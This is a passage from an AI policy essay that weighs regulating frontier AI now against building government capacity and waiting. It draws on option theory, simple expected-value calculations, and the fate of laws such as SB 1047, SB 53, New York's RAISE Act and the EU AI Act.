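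Winter and Bullock would treat giving a government the power to regulate as a separate decision from using that power. For now, they would avoid restrictive rules, such as requiring developers to prove a model is safe before building it. They would start by having developers publish some information and send more sensitive details to a government office. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, which Winter and Bullock say would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

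Winter and Bullock would then add independent audits, government testing of models, security standards for model weights, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. They put hiring above everything else, and suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. These measures would shorten the time a government needs to write and enforce rules, so it could build capacity now and decide later what the rules should be. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents.

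Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, worry about the same kind of commitment in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, though they don't use option theory. They object to "extraordinary" interventions, which restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal process of making law. They think that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. They regard limits on chip exports as modest, but licences for every new model or a ban on open weights as extraordinary.

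Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest argument against trying to keep a capability from spreading, which resembles Toner's, is that the controls would have to keep growing. A government would have to control more and more of what people build and publish, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat the effort. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on resilience, such as rewards for people who report software flaws, better defences for hospitals and schools, and screening of DNA orders. They point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws faster than any human. Attackers could download those tools freely, but defenders used them too, and software became safer.

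### Which mistake lasts longer?

These writers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency and auditing as common ground, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. They disagree mainly about restrictions, and that dispute depends on whether a premature law or a missed chance to act is harder to undo.

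Suppose there is a 30% chance that a danger is real, in which case a rule would prevent 100 of harm. If the danger isn't real, the rule costs society 5 for every year it stays in force, and lawmakers take n years to repeal it. A year's wait would reveal the truth. But if the danger is real, there is a chance q that a rule passed next year would come too late. Then

value of passing the rule now = 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 5 × n = 30 − 3.5n

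value of waiting = 0.3 × (1 − q) × 100 = 30 − 30q

Passing the rule now is better if 30q is greater than 3.5n.

| Years a mistaken rule stays in force | Pass the rule now if the chance of missing the window is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | Never |

Acting and waiting can again both be irreversible, but here the risk of acting is a mistaken law rather than a sunk cost. Someone who expects bad laws to last ten years should agree with Rinehart, however quickly the window for regulation closes. Someone who thinks lawmakers would correct a mistake within a year should agree with Gibson and Tang, unless the window is very likely to stay open.

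Political gridlock doesn't by itself favour regulating now or waiting, because it raises both n and q. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Such gridlock would make a bad law hard to repeal, which people often cite as a reason for care, but it may also prevent Congress from passing a good law in time.

A decision not to regulate can also be hard to reverse. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, later cut to five. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because they thought Congress probably wouldn't repeal it or pass a federal law to fill the gap. By Rinehart's own reasoning, a long ban on state laws should have to meet the same test as the laws themselves, because it also gives up flexibility. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft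 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later draft federal bill that would override state laws for only three years.

### How have early rules aged?

Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of a premature law. Congress feared that people would use digital recorders to make perfect copies of music, so it required the machines to limit repeat copying and made manufacturers pay royalties. People soon began copying music on personal computers, which the Act left out. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the Act didn't cover an early portable MP3 player either.

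The Act is good evidence that lawmakers find it hard to predict technology, though personal computers were already common in 1992, so the drafting was partly to blame. It is weaker evidence that premature laws do lasting damage. Congress never repealed it, but a rule for machines that hardly anyone buys costs society very little, so in the formula n is large but the yearly cost is close to zero. Encryption policy is a better example of a costly mistake. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that it always have a way to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action ended these restrictions, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe, but it took most of the 1990s. Online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

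California's SB 1047 had a different weakness. The bill would have placed safety requirements on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. Winter and Bullock say R1 would have made the bill's threshold more or less obsolete within months, and that changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

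Whether they are right depends on what the threshold was for. The largest laboratories would almost certainly still have been above it, so it would have kept working as a frontier rule in Toner's sense, though not as a rule covering every model with a given level of ability. An earlier version of the bill had a definition that officials could update more easily, and legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure small companies that the law would never reach them. A rule that officials can change at any time also gives companies less certainty, and Rinehart points out that companies will support regulation to get certainty.

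The veto is also evidence of how much a legislature loses by waiting. California could still pass a law a year later, but only a narrower one. That law, SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law, which lost safety and liability provisions.

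The European Union made some definitions in its AI Act easy to change, but not others. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Article 51 (as given on ai-act-law.eu) requires the European Commission to amend that number when technical progress makes this necessary, which doesn't take a new law. But the Commission can't change the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock say this decision has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new one and must take on all the duties that follow.

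Waiting had helped the EU earlier. The Commission published its first proposal in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models. If the EU had passed the 2021 text at once, the law would have had no chapter on the models that now cause the most concern.

### Where do the laws stand?

| Law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
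| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, registration open |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

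The American laws are close to what Winter and Bullock wanted first. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, while acting too late may leave society exposed. The law applies learning by doing to regulation by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. But Singer and colleagues expect California's first decisions about how to apply the law to shape the state's approach for years, so even a light rule can commit the state to a course.

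New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts extra duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For developers above the revenue threshold, a first fine would be less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. The state is building the means to enforce the law before it takes effect. It opened registration in November, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

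New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but some reports may come too late to be useful. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a theft of weights counts as a critical incident if it results in death or injury. By then, the thief has had the model for some time. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, which protects sensitive details but prevents outside researchers from learning from the reports.

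Two New York legislators have already proposed a stronger law. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that they introduced it at the end of October, citing recent incidents with AI systems. Companies would have to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, and within 72 hours of any significant increase in a model's risk. State-licensed examiners would check the companies' claims. A state office could limit the computing power that developers use for training if necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The bill would also cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have no public product yet.

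Legislators therefore want to change who the law covers before the original definition has taken effect. This supports Winter and Bullock's warning about fixed thresholds, but also suggests that a modest first law doesn't stop lawmakers from seeking a stronger one. The new bill hasn't passed, so we don't yet know whether New York will use the option it has created. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

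The EU passed detailed rules before it had the means to apply them. European standards bodies were supposed to explain how developers of high-risk systems could comply, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated that month. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the rules. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the official journal on 24 July, nine days before many of the rules would have applied. By then, careful companies had probably spent money preparing.

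The EU moved its deadlines by a year or more, which is some evidence that early laws can be undone, but their content was harder to change. Raposo (2026) wanted the EU to reduce what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it mostly just postponed them.

### Rules that expire, adapt or switch on

Lawmakers can limit the loss from a mistaken rule with a *sunset clause*, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the earlier example, a mistaken rule that would otherwise last ten years has an expected loss of 0.7 × 5 × 10 = 35. A two-year sunset reduces this by 28, to 7. But lawmakers may also fail to renew a rule that people still need. If there is a 20% chance of this, and the lapse would lose half of the rule's benefit, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 50 = 3. The sunset is clearly worthwhile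 here. If lawmakers could be trusted to repeal a bad rule within two and a half years anyway, the sunset would not be worthwhile, because it would reduce the expected loss from a mistaken rule by only 1.75.

Sunset clauses have had mixed results. In 1994, Congress banned some semi-automatic weapons for ten years, but let the ban lapse in 2004 even though many people still supported it. The 2001 Patriot Act gave the government new surveillance powers, several of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made most of those permanent in 2006. Lawmakers have to reconsider a law when it is due to expire, but they won't necessarily base their decision on the evidence.

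A *delegated definition* leaves a detail, such as a computing threshold, to an agency that can update it without a new law. This would have solved the problem with SB 1047's fixed sum, but an agency still has to find time to make the change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note in which the Commission prioritized reviewing its computing threshold that year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Delegation also gives unelected officials power over an important industry. Winter and Bullock accept that this is a real drawback, and suggest giving agencies narrow authority, overseen by elected politicians.

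An *if-then commitment* is a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require developers to check their customers' identities once any model can break into a well-defended test network without human help. Lawmakers could debate the requirement calmly in advance, and companies would pay nothing unless a model gained that ability. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is similar, because each new piece of evidence changes what a firm may do.

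OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was an early company version of an if-then commitment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating, but adopted extra protections. An if-then commitment therefore has to specify the consequence as carefully as the trigger. It also matters who does the measuring, because a developer that would have to delay a profitable model has a reason to find that the model falls just short of the trigger.

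### What if nobody uses the option?

Preparing now gives governments the option to regulate later, but that option is worth little if they won't recognise when to use it or won't have the will. A reader of Bullock's shorter article in AI Frontiers objected that some harms never produce a clear moment to act. If automated systems each make slightly worse decisions about loans, job applications and insurance claims, nobody may have a reason to sue, and the new pattern can become normal before any official decides to act.

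The earlier figures can show how much this matters. Suppose a mistaken rule would last five years, and a government that waits without preparing has a 50% chance of missing the window if the danger is real. Building capacity costs 4 and reduces that chance to 20%. Let u be the chance that the government acts when it should. Passing the rule now is worth 30 − 3.5 × 5 = 12.5. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 × u = 15u, and building capacity first is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 × u − 4 = 24u − 4.

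| Chance that the government acts when it should | Pass the rule now | Wait | Build capacity, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 12 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

Building capacity is the best choice only if u is above about 69%. Below that, the government should pass the rule now, despite the 70% chance that it will prove unnecessary, because it can't count on acting later.

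In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), the business strategy scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal explained why organisations often fail to use their options. A company testing a drug against one disease can stop if the trial fails. A company with looser aims can respond to each disappointment by changing the product or looking for another market, so it never has clear proof of failure and keeps spending. Options reasoning works well only when the company can tell when to stop. Adner and Levinthal propose fixing the goals and stopping conditions in advance, but this gives up some of the flexibility that made the project attractive.

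Their examples concern projects that companies should abandon, while governments more often fail to start, but the same reasoning applies. Letting an agency redefine "dangerous" as technology changes keeps a rule from becoming obsolete, but it also makes it easier for officials to keep postponing the rule by raising the threshold after each new warning. The US health department was slow to have its mpox vaccine bottled, which shows that an agency can fail to use an option even after it has paid for the expensive part.

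Winter and Bullock can reply that u isn't fixed. Officials who receive regular reports and test models themselves are more likely to notice a danger, and are better placed to persuade politicians that it is real. If u is 50% without capacity and 80% with it, building capacity is worth 15.2 and waiting is worth 7.5. But better information won't help much if the government lacks political will. Bullock concedes that he can't promise everyone will agree on when advanced AI has become dangerous enough to regulate.

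Winter and Bullock also think that a treaty banning frontier AI, or a moratorium on new data centres, has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. In that case the value of 12.5 for passing the rule now is irrelevant, and the government should compare building capacity, worth 24u − 4, with waiting, worth 15u. Building capacity is better if u is above 44%. This reply is convincing for the most sweeping proposals, but much less so for narrower rules that a legislature could pass this year, such as a requirement to build screening into DNA synthesisers.

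Governments may also act too readily, because officials who have powers and staff may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock discuss this objection at more length than the possibility that governments will do nothing. They rely on oversight by elected politicians to prevent such overreach. That oversight could also reduce u, because anyone who can block a mistaken intervention can also block a necessary one. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the accumulation of such veto points for the US government's weak record on resilience.

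An if-then commitment reduces the need for political will during a crisis, because lawmakers vote beforehand. Suppose an automatic trigger misses a real danger 10% of the time and goes off falsely 10% of the time. With the same capacity cost of 4, the trigger is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 25 − 4, or about 15.9. That beats leaving the decision to the government if u is below about 83%. A trigger that missed 40% of real dangers would be better only if u were below about 53%. How far to automate a rule therefore depends on whether lawmakers trust their tests more than their successors. They can also let the legislature cancel a rule after it takes effect, so that a deadlock leaves the protection in place.

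Resilience doesn't depend on a trigger. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer whether or not any official recognises that a dangerous model has arrived. For a government that doubts it will act in time, this may be the best argument for Kapoor and Narayanan's approach. But somebody has to do the work early enough, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it requires lawmakers to fund it and agencies to cooperate, which the US government has often failed to do.
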